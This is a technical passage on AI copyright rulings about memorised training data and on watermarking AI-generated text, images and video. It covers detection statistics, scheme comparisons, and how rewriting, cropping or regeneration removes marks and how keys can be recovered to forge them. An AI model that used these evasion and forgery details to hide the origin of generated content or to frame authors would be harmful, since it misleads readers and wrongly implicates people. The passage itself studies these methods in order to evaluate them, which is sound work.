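In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model can be a copy of the works it learned from. The High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) concerned Stable Diffusion. Getty had withdrawn its claim about the training itself, so the remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had unlawfully brought into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file in the cloud, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some point contained the work. Both sides agreed that the weights did not store the visual information in Getty's pictures, so the model was not an infringing copy, even though training had involved copying the pictures elsewhere. The agreement also meant that the court did not have to decide what would follow if someone could extract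 a picture from the weights.

GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Männer". The Munich regional court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had turned web search off and asked simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a particular song were, and received recognisable versions.

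OpenAI argued that a user can provoke almost any output, and gave as an example 13 riddles whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the example helped GEMA, whose own prompts had needed no such steering. They also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. That reasoning is sound for long passages of original text, even though the court had no control experiment like those of Cooper and colleagues.

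The court held that memorisation is reproduction under German copyright law, even though the lyrics are scattered across the model's weights and nobody can locate them. It compared this to compressed music and image files. In its view, the legal exception for text and data mining covers assembling a training set but not copies that remain in the model. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers.

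The two courts applied different laws to different facts, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. Neither ruling decides whether models in general contain their training data, and the measurements on books suggest that the question has to be settled for each work separately. For example, a court could reasonably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains *1984*, but it would have trouble finding that the model contains *Sandman Slim*.

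Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal the finding on infringing copies, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. It took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). That appeal was still open on 19 August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

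By then the Munich regional court had ruled for GEMA again, on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* summarises the case, which involved six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The court again treated memorisation as reproduction and refused to apply the text-and-data-mining exception. The order in LG München I (2026) also forbids Suno from copying the songs in the United States for training. At EU level, an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

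## Marking text as it is generated

Tracing an output starts with knowing which model produced it. A provider can make its model easier to identify by adding a watermark to text during generation. Someone with the right key can then test whether a paragraph probably came from that provider's model.

Current text watermarks are patterns in the choice of words, because hidden spaces or odd characters would be easy to strip out. They act at the last stage of generation, when a program draws the next token from the model's probabilities. As Raschka notes in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, a provider can therefore add a watermark to an existing model without retraining it. For the same reason, anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

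All the main designs rely on a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and the last few tokens and returns numbers that look random but are always the same for the same inputs. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* compares this to generating coin tosses from a secret number. The tosses look fair to anyone who doesn't know the number, but someone who does can reproduce the series and check whether other tosses match it. A fair coin would match 12 tosses in a row only once in 4,096 tries.

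### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the green lists used earlier to explain p-values. At each position, the pseudorandom function decides which tokens are green and which are red. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual:

p′_i = exp(z_i + δg_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j + δg_j)

where g_i is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. With δ = 2, each green token's weight grows by a factor of about 7.4 relative to the red ones.

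Suppose a model has to continue "The weather today was cold and", and gives "grey" a probability of 0.8 and "overcast" 0.2. If only "grey" is green, its probability rises to 0.97. If only "overcast" is green, the probability of "grey" falls to 0.35. If both have the same colour, their probabilities don't change. When the four combinations are equally likely, "grey" has an average probability of 0.73, so over many contexts and keys the watermarked model writes "grey" less often than the original would. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but increases the distortion.

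To test a text, the examiner recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, G green tokens out of T give

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

With 130 green tokens out of 200, z is 30/7.07, or 4.24. Under the normal approximation, unmarked text would reach this about once in 90,000 tests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as an example threshold, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In a strict version of the scheme that never allows red tokens, 16 tokens are enough to reach z = 4.

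A strict ban on red tokens would damage the text wherever only one word is right. The softer version does less damage. If a red token has a probability of 0.99 and all the alternatives are green, it still has a probability of 0.93 after the adjustment. But the watermark then has little influence on which token is chosen, so that position provides little evidence of a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which a person and a model would finish in the same way.

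### Gumbel-max sampling

In 2022, Scott Aaronson proposed a different approach, which changes the source of the randomness but not the model's probabilities. For every token v, the function turns the key, the recent context and the token into a number R_v between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the largest value of R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v. This is equivalent to picking the token with the smallest value of −ln(R_v)/p_v.

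In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) describe the rule as a race in which each token must cover a distance of −ln(R_v) at speed p_v. The first to finish becomes the next token. The table's keyed numbers are invented, and its probabilities come from an example in *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026), an article about an open-source program for running language models.

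| Candidate | Probability | Keyed number R | Distance, −ln R | Finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.59 |
| mat | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 1.61 |
| chair | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.89 |

Here "table" wins, although "mat" is the most probable word. The keyed numbers change with the context, and over many contexts "mat" would win more often than either of the other words.

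It wins exactly as often as it should. If R is uniformly random, the distance −ln R follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The chance that v finishes around time t is then p_v exp(−p_v t), and the chance that all the others are still running is exp(−(1 − p_v)t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

P(v wins) = ∫₀^∞ p_v exp(−t) dt = p_v

A scheme with this property is distortion-free because, averaged over all possible keys, every next token keeps the probability the model gave it. When Rialland and colleagues repeated the draw 20,000 times, the three words appeared in roughly their original proportions.

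The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and gives it a score of

s = −ln(1 − R)

It needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. In unmarked text R is just a random number, and the score has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In marked text the winners tend to have a high R. If the chosen token had a probability of 1/n, its R behaves like the largest of n random numbers, and its average score is

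1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

A token chosen with a probability of 0.5 therefore scores 1.5 on average, and one with a probability of 0.1 scores about 2.9. A 100-token passage in which every token had a probability of 0.5 would score about 150. Unmarked text of the same length would score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and would have about a 6 in a million chance of reaching 150. The normal approximation would put that chance far too low, at 3 in 10 million, so detectors use the exact distribution of the sum (a Gamma distribution).

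At a probability of 0.95, the average score is about 1.03. A hundred such tokens would score about 103, well within the normal range for unmarked text, and it would take more than 20,000 to reach the same five standard deviations. This is why code, formulas and fixed facts carry little signal. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is correct.

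### The SynthID-Text tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, belongs to the same family but chooses the next token by a knockout tournament. Raschka's example has four candidates to follow "The weather today is cold and", and three keyed functions that each give every candidate a 0 or a 1. A real system has perhaps 30 or more functions.

| Candidate | Probability | First function | Second function | Third function |
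|---|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program draws eight words from the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times, and pairs them off. In each round, a different function assigns each word a 1 or a 0. A word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and ties are broken at random. In Raschka's example, the first round leaves "cloudy", "gray", "overcast" and another "gray". In the second, one "gray" wins a tie against "cloudy", and "overcast" beats the other "gray" by 1 to 0. The remaining "gray" then beats "overcast" in the third and final round.

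A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion entrants, but the program can calculate the effect of a round directly. If g(v) is a token's bit in that round, its probability becomes

p′(v) = p(v) × (1 + g(v) − Σ_w p(w)g(w))

For the table above, three rounds raise the probability of "gray" from 0.50 to about 0.82. Under another key, "gray" might have two or three zeros and become less likely. Since each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the increases and decreases cancel when averaged over keys, so SynthID-Text is distortion-free in the same sense as Gumbel-max sampling.

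To check a text, the detector computes the bits for each token and averages them. Unmarked text should have about as many ones as zeros, while tournament winners have more ones. The winner has a 1 three times out of four when two different words meet, but only half the time when a word meets itself, so a word that fills nearly all the places in the draw adds almost no detectable signal.

### Repeated contexts and repeated answers

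"Distortion-free" describes an average over keys, but a provider reuses the same key. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) argues that Aaronson's scheme systematically biases a model's outputs, as green lists do, and that the bias is easy to notice on some prompts. This is compatible with the proof above. Each draw is fair when the key is chosen at random, but with a fixed key the same four words always produce the same keyed numbers.

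*Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can get caught in a loop if it returns to an earlier context. The usual remedy is to sample normally whenever a context repeats within an answer, which makes the answer as a whole follow the model's own distribution. Sander and colleagues also count each pair of context and token only once during detection, because repeated scores are not independent evidence.

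Under plain Gumbel-max sampling, the key and the context determine every word, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same reply. Any remedy must restore some randomness that the detector cannot predict, which weakens the signal. Li Xiang, the first author of the paper on OpenAI's watermark textGrain, explained the compromise to Fan (樊, 2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview for *China Science Daily*. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as warm or cold. Half of the keys could raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half could lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%, and both words remain possible under any one key.

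An even choice between two words contains one bit of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and a 70–30 choice contains 0.88 bits, so the key has removed 0.12 bits. Sander and colleagues prove that a distortion-free scheme can't gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes, so no design can avoid the trade-off entirely. textGrain lets the provider limit the share of entropy that the key may remove. At each token, it solves an optimisation problem that spreads the model's probabilities over a table of keyed numbers. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) confirms that this limit makes detection harder, and shows that the simple sum OpenAI proposed as a detector is optimal only if the number of columns in the table stays fixed.

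Other schemes restore diversity more simply. Meta's first TextSeal tosses a coin at each token to decide which of two keys to use. The detector doesn't know the result, so it averages the scores from both, which halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. AutoMark, another recent scheme, mixes the keyed number with fresh noise η:

R̃ = Φ(ρ Φ⁻¹(R) + √(1 − ρ²) η)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which keeps the result uniform between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1 the key determines every token, and at ρ = 0 there is no watermark. TextSeal2 combines this formula with a single merged key. Its detection rate on 100-token answers was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's at equal diversity and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

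### Serving speed

Providers often speed up a large model with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the draft model gives "mat" a probability of 0.9 and "floor" 0.1, while the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the draft is "mat", the large model accepts it two times out of three and otherwise writes "floor". If the draft is "floor", the large model always accepts it. The final token is therefore "mat" 60% of the time, the same as if the large model generated the token alone.

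The replacement token is hard to watermark. Using the same keyed numbers for it would distort the output, because those numbers already selected the draft token. Using fresh random numbers leaves the token unmarked, and replacements made up about a third of the text in Sander and colleagues' experiments. The program could instead compare the two watermarked distributions, but then the large model accepts fewer drafts and generation slows down. *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models* (Hu and Huang, 2024) presented this conflict as unavoidable, but *Improving the Trade-Off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* later found that it is not absolute.

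TextSeal2 avoids much of the loss by continuing the race. When the draft token finishes, every other token has some distance left to run. If the distances are exponential, the remaining distances have the same distribution as the original ones, so the program can run a second race over them to choose the replacement, and the detector can still recognise the winner.

Sander and colleagues compared the schemes on 200-token answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, at equal diversity and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

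| Scheme | Detected, ordinary generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

With its own method for speculative decoding, textGrain reached 84%, but the model produced 5% fewer tokens per round. Some entries are uncertain by up to six points either way, so the small differences in the middle column mean little. The fall in the right-hand column is too large to be chance, so a detection rate measured in ordinary generation may not apply to text from a busy commercial service.

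### Keyrings and TextOrca

Mistral, the French AI company, published its own scheme, Keyrings, on 2 December 2026. Keyrings uses Gumbel-max sampling but restores diversity differently. It holds several keyrings of several keys each and secretly chooses one for each request, so two people who send the same prompt usually get different answers. Mistral tried between 1 and 64 keyrings. The program can also mix in private noise using AutoMark's formula.

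TextOrca, the detector, gives more weight to tokens that had plausible alternatives. It needs no calibration on sample texts and returns a conservative p-value, meaning one that should not overstate the evidence. It also works on text from other Gumbel-max schemes, and it detected more watermarked answers in TextSeal's outputs than TextSeal's official detector did.

In Mistral's main test, the two versions of Keyrings detected 91 to 95% of watermarked answers at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. The answers were 256 tokens long and came from a model that Mistral calls ML4. Mistral compared the schemes at the same loss of diversity, measured by how much the watermark increased the overlap in wording between answers to the same prompt. Keyrings outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2, and did so again on two Qwen models. A computer has checked the proofs behind the method's guarantees.

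The test measured detection in unedited answers of a fixed length, so the figures do not apply to short or reworded passages. The ranking also depends on who ran the comparison. In OpenAI's tests, textGrain matched or beat its rivals, while in Meta's, TextSeal2 matched the best in ordinary generation and was clearly ahead in speculative decoding. Each company was testing its own scheme, and they used different models, text lengths and settings.

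### Effects on quality

Google DeepMind ran probably the most realistic test of whether watermarking affects quality. It served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. According to Anthropic, the difference was not statistically significant, and people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

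Watermarking has also had little or no measurable effect on benchmark scores. Rialland and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on school mathematics, short programs and following instructions, with and without a two-key watermark. The scores differed by 1.2 to 2 percentage points, not always in the same direction, and the margins of error overlapped. Mistral found no significant difference for Keyrings, including in tasks where a model works as an agent. Fan writes that OpenAI reported no practically meaningful loss for its Astra model.

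These tests would probably not reveal a loss of diversity, because someone rating a single answer can't tell that the next user received the same one. Someone who generates 50 slogans and picks the best would be more likely to notice.

### Which providers mark text

For years the main obstacle to watermarking generated text was commercial. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but the company was divided over releasing them. Some ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if its text were watermarked. Google deployed SynthID-Text in Gemini. The other large providers followed in 2026, when the EU AI Act began to require machine-readable marks.

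Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists many older models too, and covers Claude's apps, the API and the cloud services that resell it. For six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or the limits on which candidate tokens the program can draw.

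OpenAI took a narrower approach. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, would start marking eligible users' text in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere could switch the watermark on for some models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector.

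Mistral began marking text on 2 December. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* states that marking is always on in Vibe, its assistant, and off by default in the API and in Studio, its platform for developers. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own machines must supply and keep their own keys. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* that source code and transcriptions are not marked.

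A paragraph without a detectable watermark could have come from a person, an open-weight model, an API customer who left watermarking off, or a model whose watermark was too weak to detect. Each provider also has its own key, so a detector for Claude's watermark can't recognise text from ChatGPT.

### What a hit shows

A positive result means the model was probably involved in producing the text at some point, but it doesn't establish who the author was. In Anthropic's words, the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Li Xiang made the same point about textGrain, which can't measure how much of a text a person wrote.

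For example, suppose a student writes an essay of 1,000 tokens and asks a model to correct only the grammar. The model generates the whole essay again, but it assigns a probability close to 1 to every token it copies, so those tokens carry almost no watermark signal. If it makes 20 corrections, and each new token had a probability of 0.5, the essay would score about 1,010 with Gumbel-max sampling. Unmarked text of the same length scores 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 32, so no reasonable threshold would flag the essay.

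If the student instead asks the model to smooth the essay's prose, the model might choose 300 tokens freely. The expected score is then 1,150, nearly five standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. The argument, the evidence and most of the words could still be the student's. A detector that returns only "watermark found" would give the same result for this essay as for one the model wrote from a one-line prompt.

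If someone writes an article in Korean and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the watermark at full strength because Claude chooses every English word. A teacher or editor who treats the watermark as proof of ghostwriting would wrongly accuse people who use Claude to translate their own writing.

Mistral warns that one generated section can cause its detector to flag a whole document, because the detector doesn't separate marked text from the unmarked text around it. A detector can also miss a short marked passage in a long document. A marked passage of 100 tokens that scores five standard deviations above average on its own would raise the score of a 1,000-token document by only about 1.6 standard deviations. Testing each section separately would find the passage, but each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

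Watermarks are hard to detect in short passages under any scheme. The signal grows in proportion to the length of a text and the noise with its square root, so a passage has to be four times as long for its score to be twice as many standard deviations above the average. At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo. It did substantially worse on mathematics. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* explains that the EU's code of practice requires marking only for text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most emails and social media posts are probably shorter.

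### Rewriting

Copying, printing or photographing a text does not remove a watermark, because the words stay the same. Changing the words does. OpenAI replaced some words in 400-token passages with synonyms and ran its detector again. Fan gives the results:

| Words replaced | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The fall is so steep because changing one token also removes evidence from the tokens that follow it. The detector recomputes the keyed numbers from the preceding tokens, and vLLM, for example, uses the last four by default. With that setting, a token counts as evidence only if it and the four before it are intact. If an editor changes 10% of tokens at random, about 59% of positions still count. At 25%, only about 24% do. OpenAI's context length may be different, but any scheme that depends on preceding words will lose signal in this way.

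A watermark survives editing better when each green list depends on fewer preceding tokens. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token text is green, and each list depends only on the token before it. An editor who changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 tokens red. The remaining 600 green tokens give z = 6.3, far above the threshold. This is an ideal case, because the signal before editing is weaker if the model only favours green tokens or the text is only a few hundred tokens long.

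Machine translation and thorough paraphrasing remove more of the watermark signal than swapping synonyms does, and replacing every word removes it completely. Anthropic accepts this and adds that it is arguable whether such a text still counts as AI-generated. Raschka expects people who want to avoid detection to pass Claude's text through a smaller model on their own computer, which would probably make the writing slightly worse. A text watermark is therefore better at identifying undisguised text than text whose origin someone is determined to hide.

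### Forgery

Someone might also add a watermark to text that the model did not write, for example to discredit the real author or to blame a provider for something harmful. A low false positive rate does not protect against this, because the rate is calculated for text whose writer knew nothing about the key. The European Commission (2026) studied marking techniques for text, with the difficulty of learning and forging a mark as one of its criteria, and judged existing techniques promising.

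In experiments on four open-weight models, one attack recovered the secret key of a distortion-free scheme that takes its random numbers from a hidden sequence. Anyone with the key could then forge any amount of text that the detector would attribute to those models. The result doesn't transfer directly to SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max sampling, which derive their random numbers from the context, but it shows that leaving the model's probabilities unchanged is not enough to keep a key secret.

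The length of the context also affects how easily a watermark can be forged. If a green list depends only on the preceding token, someone who collects enough of a model's output could learn which words the watermark favours after common ones such as "the". Using four preceding tokens makes forgery harder because there are far more combinations to learn, but it also makes the watermark easier to damage by editing.

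Publishing a key would let anyone check a text for the signal, but also let anyone imitate it. As a compromise, TextSeal and TextSeal2 use one public key and one private key. Anyone can run a weaker test with the public key, while the provider keeps the private key for a full test that can expose manipulation of the public signal.

A person can misuse a watermark without forging it. For example, they can take a watermarked answer of 400 tokens and insert the word "not" into its most important sentence. This disrupts the watermark at only a few token positions, so the detector still reports it, although the text now states the opposite of what the model wrote.

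## Marking images, audio and video

Pictures offer more room for a watermark than text does. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains nearly 800,000 colour values, and a viewer won't notice if each changes very slightly. A provider can add the watermark to the finished pixels, build it into the decoder that produces the pixels, or put it in the noise from which generation starts. The choice affects how much computation it takes to check for the watermark and how easily someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

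### In the finished pixels

Google's SynthID marks a picture after the model has finished it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that learn together. An encoder takes in a picture and returns a nearly identical one, and a detector gives any picture a score. Training looks for the pair that minimises the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

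Here x is a picture, f the encoder, g the detector, and τ a random edit such as cropping or compression. The function ℓ penalises wrong answers, with the first term covering missed watermarks and the second false alarms. The distance d measures how different the original and the marked picture look. A larger limit ε makes the mark more robust but easier to see.

The encoder can also hide a message, called the payload, which might identify the model or the customer. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Reading a message is harder than detecting a mark, so SynthID-Image uses a separate score to decide whether a mark is present. After the most severe edits in Google's tests, the detector read 98.07% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be right in only about 7% of pictures, so a dependable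 message has to be shorter and contain some redundancy.

To turn that score into a p-value, Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being tested, p is 0.0005. This method assumes that the picture resembles the reference set, but not that anything behaves like a coin toss. The program can make the same comparison with marked pictures and decline to answer if the result is unclear.

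Google chose this design mainly because it works with any image model. A single encoder can serve all models, with the payload distinguishing between them, whereas a mark tied to one model's architecture would need a new detector for each model. Google aimed to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate an image.

The encoder alters every picture it marks, which can add visible flaws. Logos, black-and-white photographs and pictures with large uniform areas are the hardest to mark invisibly, and a provider may decide to leave some of them unmarked. Gowal and colleagues had people look for flaws in 1,000 generated pictures, with and without a watermark. SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any of the seven rival models they tested.

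### In the decoder

The Stable Signature technique puts the watermark into the weights of the decoder, the last part of a model such as FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study that the European Commission ordered from an independent expert and published in May, describes the two stages. The developers first train an extractor, a network that reads binary messages from pictures. They then fine-tune the decoder until the extractor reads the same message, the signature, in every picture the decoder produces. After that, marking a picture takes no extra computation.

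The examiner counts how many extracted bits match the signature. With a 48-bit signature, 41 or more bits would match about 3 times in 10 million if the bits from an unmarked picture were independent, fair coin tosses. But Gowal and colleagues warn that extracted bits usually don't behave this way, so the examiner should measure the false positive rate on real pictures instead.

Each decoder has one fixed signature, so a provider that wants to tell customers apart must fine-tune a separate decoder for each. A related method gives every copy of the model its own mark by adjusting the filters throughout the generator according to a code.

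This design suits open-weight models better than the others do, because the download contains no separate marking step that a user could delete. A user with some technical skill can still retrain or replace the decoder. Fritz also finds that such methods often reduce image quality and are less robust when another model regenerates the picture.

### In the starting noise

The last option is to change the random grid from which the network starts, without changing the network itself. A Tree-Ring watermark uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. The program sets the values on a few concentric rings of this transform to zero, converts the result back into a grid, and generates the picture as usual. The pattern is circular because rotating a picture also rotates its transform, which leaves a ring where it was. The watermark can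 show that a picture is marked, but it carries little other information.

In ordinary noise, each number is equally likely to be positive or negative. Gaussian Shading uses a secret key to set every sign, but leaves the size of each number random. If the noise begins 0.8, −1.3, 0.2, −0.4 and the key requires plus, plus, minus, minus, the program uses 0.8, 1.3, −0.2, −0.4.

To read either mark, the detector has to recover the noise from the finished picture by running generation backwards. In the notation used for FLUX.1, a denoising step replaces z with z′ = z − (σ − σ′)v, where v is the network's prediction and the noise level falls from σ to σ′. Undoing this exactly would mean adding (σ − σ′)v back. But the network computed v from z, which is the very thing the detector is looking for. The detector uses the prediction at z′ instead:

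ẑ = z′ + (σ − σ′) v(z′, σ′)

The equivalent procedure for Stable Diffusion is called DDIM inversion. It is more accurate with smaller steps. Suppose one number in the noise is 2.00 and the network predicts v = 1.20. With 50 steps of 0.02, the first step gives 1.976. If the network predicts 1.19 at that point, the reverse step returns 1.9998. With four steps of 0.25, the first step gives 1.70. If the network predicts 1.08 at that point, the reverse step returns 1.97, an error 150 times as large. These errors build up from step to step.

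The detector also loses some detail when it first converts the pixels back into a grid. It usually has to run the network without the prompt, because someone who finds a picture online doesn't know what the user typed. Compression and cropping may also have changed the file. The reconstruction is therefore approximate, and its accuracy varies with the model, the number of steps and what has been done to the file.

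An approximate reconstruction can be enough because the detector combines evidence from the whole grid. FLUX.1 uses 65,536 numbers for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. In an unmarked picture, about half of the recovered signs would match the key. If the signs were independent, the standard deviation would be 128 signs, so a 51% match would be about five standard deviations above chance.

Reading a watermark's message takes more accuracy than detecting the watermark. If each bit of a 256-bit message determines 256 signs and 70% of the recovered signs are right, a majority vote almost never gets a bit wrong. If only 55% are right, it gets about 5% of the bits wrong. Errors in neighbouring signs tend to occur together, so a real detector would do worse than this.

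Here, identifying a picture's origin involves the model's internal computation. To look for such a mark in the red stop sign, an examiner would run FLUX.1's network in reverse and estimate a value that existed only during generation. Someone tracing the colour could use that estimate to regenerate the picture approximately, but the detector keeps only the pattern. Some methods apply the same reversal to unmarked pictures.

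Gaussian Shading provably gives a single marked picture the same distribution as an unmarked one, but, as with text watermarks, only on average over keys. A provider that reuses one key starts every picture from noise with the same signs, so its pictures vary less. Tree-Ring distorts the noise even in a single picture, which lowers quality and variety.

The PRC watermark avoids repetition by using a fresh set of signs each time, taken from a pseudorandom error-correcting code. The signs look random to anyone without the key, but they satisfy hidden rules. For example, three particular signs might always have a positive product. Of 1,000 such rules, about 500 would hold by chance in unmarked noise, compared with about 756 in a marked picture with 10% of its signs wrong. With 30% wrong, about 532 would hold, so this design needs either a more accurate reconstruction or many more rules. The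 watermark can also carry a message.

Checking for a mark in the starting noise is slow because it requires running the network backwards. Gowal and colleagues rejected this approach partly for that reason, since they expect people and platforms to check pictures far more often than models generate them. This mark is also the easiest to leave out of an open-weight model, because ordinary program code draws the noise before the network runs.

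| Place of the mark | What it can carry | Cost of marking | Cost of a check | What a user with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished pixels (SynthID-Image) | 136 bits in the partner version | An extra network for each picture | One run of a detector network | Skip the encoder |
| Decoder (Stable Signature) | One fixed signature per decoder | Fine-tuning, then nothing | One run of an extractor network | Retrain or replace the decoder |
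| Starting noise (Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, PRC) | Presence only, or a message | Almost nothing | A reversed generation run | Start from ordinary noise |

### Compression, cropping and regeneration

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with other schemes that mark finished images. They marked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 kinds of edit, and set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked images after the same edits. The table shows detection rates for each edit at its most severe. WAM and VideoSeal are from Meta, and StegaStamp is an older research system.

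| Scheme | All edits | Spatial changes, such as cropping | Loss of quality, such as compression | Several edits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| WAM | 83.4% | 76.0% | 99.4% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 76.8% | 51.7% | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| StegaStamp | 66.7% | 15.6% | 100.0% | 27.5% |

Compression had little effect on these four schemes, but spatial changes often caused the older ones to fail. Google itself chose the edits and their strengths, and had developed its own system to withstand such edits, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The comparison also left out Stable Signature and the starting-noise methods.

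Cropping has also caused failures outside the laboratory. In July 2026, Meta released an image model, Muse Image, with a watermark that it said would survive cropping. Reuters journalists Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, reported that Meta's checker missed some of the model's pictures after cropping. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*, the checker recognised all 40 test pictures before the journalists cropped them to a half or a third of their size. Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026) reports that the checker still recognised 45% of them afterwards. Yildirim gives 55%, but also writes that the checker missed more than half, which is consistent only with 45%.

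Regeneration is a harder test, in which a second model redraws the picture so that it looks much the same, and the faint signal may disappear. Gowal and colleagues write that SynthID-Image withstands weak models of this kind, but their table of detection rates doesn't cover regeneration. Fritz doubts that any method can withstand it completely.

### Video and sound

A video watermark has to survive re-encoding and the loss or reordering of frames, and marking every frame separately is slow. VideoSeal computes the watermark once every few frames and copies it to the frames in between. Fritz considers it a strong candidate but notes that the mark can become visible in flat areas or during fast movement, and that extreme warping weakens it. Developers designed most older video watermarks for copyright protection, and few people have tested them on generated video.

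SynthID watermarks the frequency components of a sound recording. A program can watermark one part of an audio or video file while the model generates the next, so marking causes less delay than it does with an image.

### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong, in the paper's sense, if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an output is still a good response to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that can lead from one good output to practically any other in a reasonable number of steps. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which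 watermark the provider uses.

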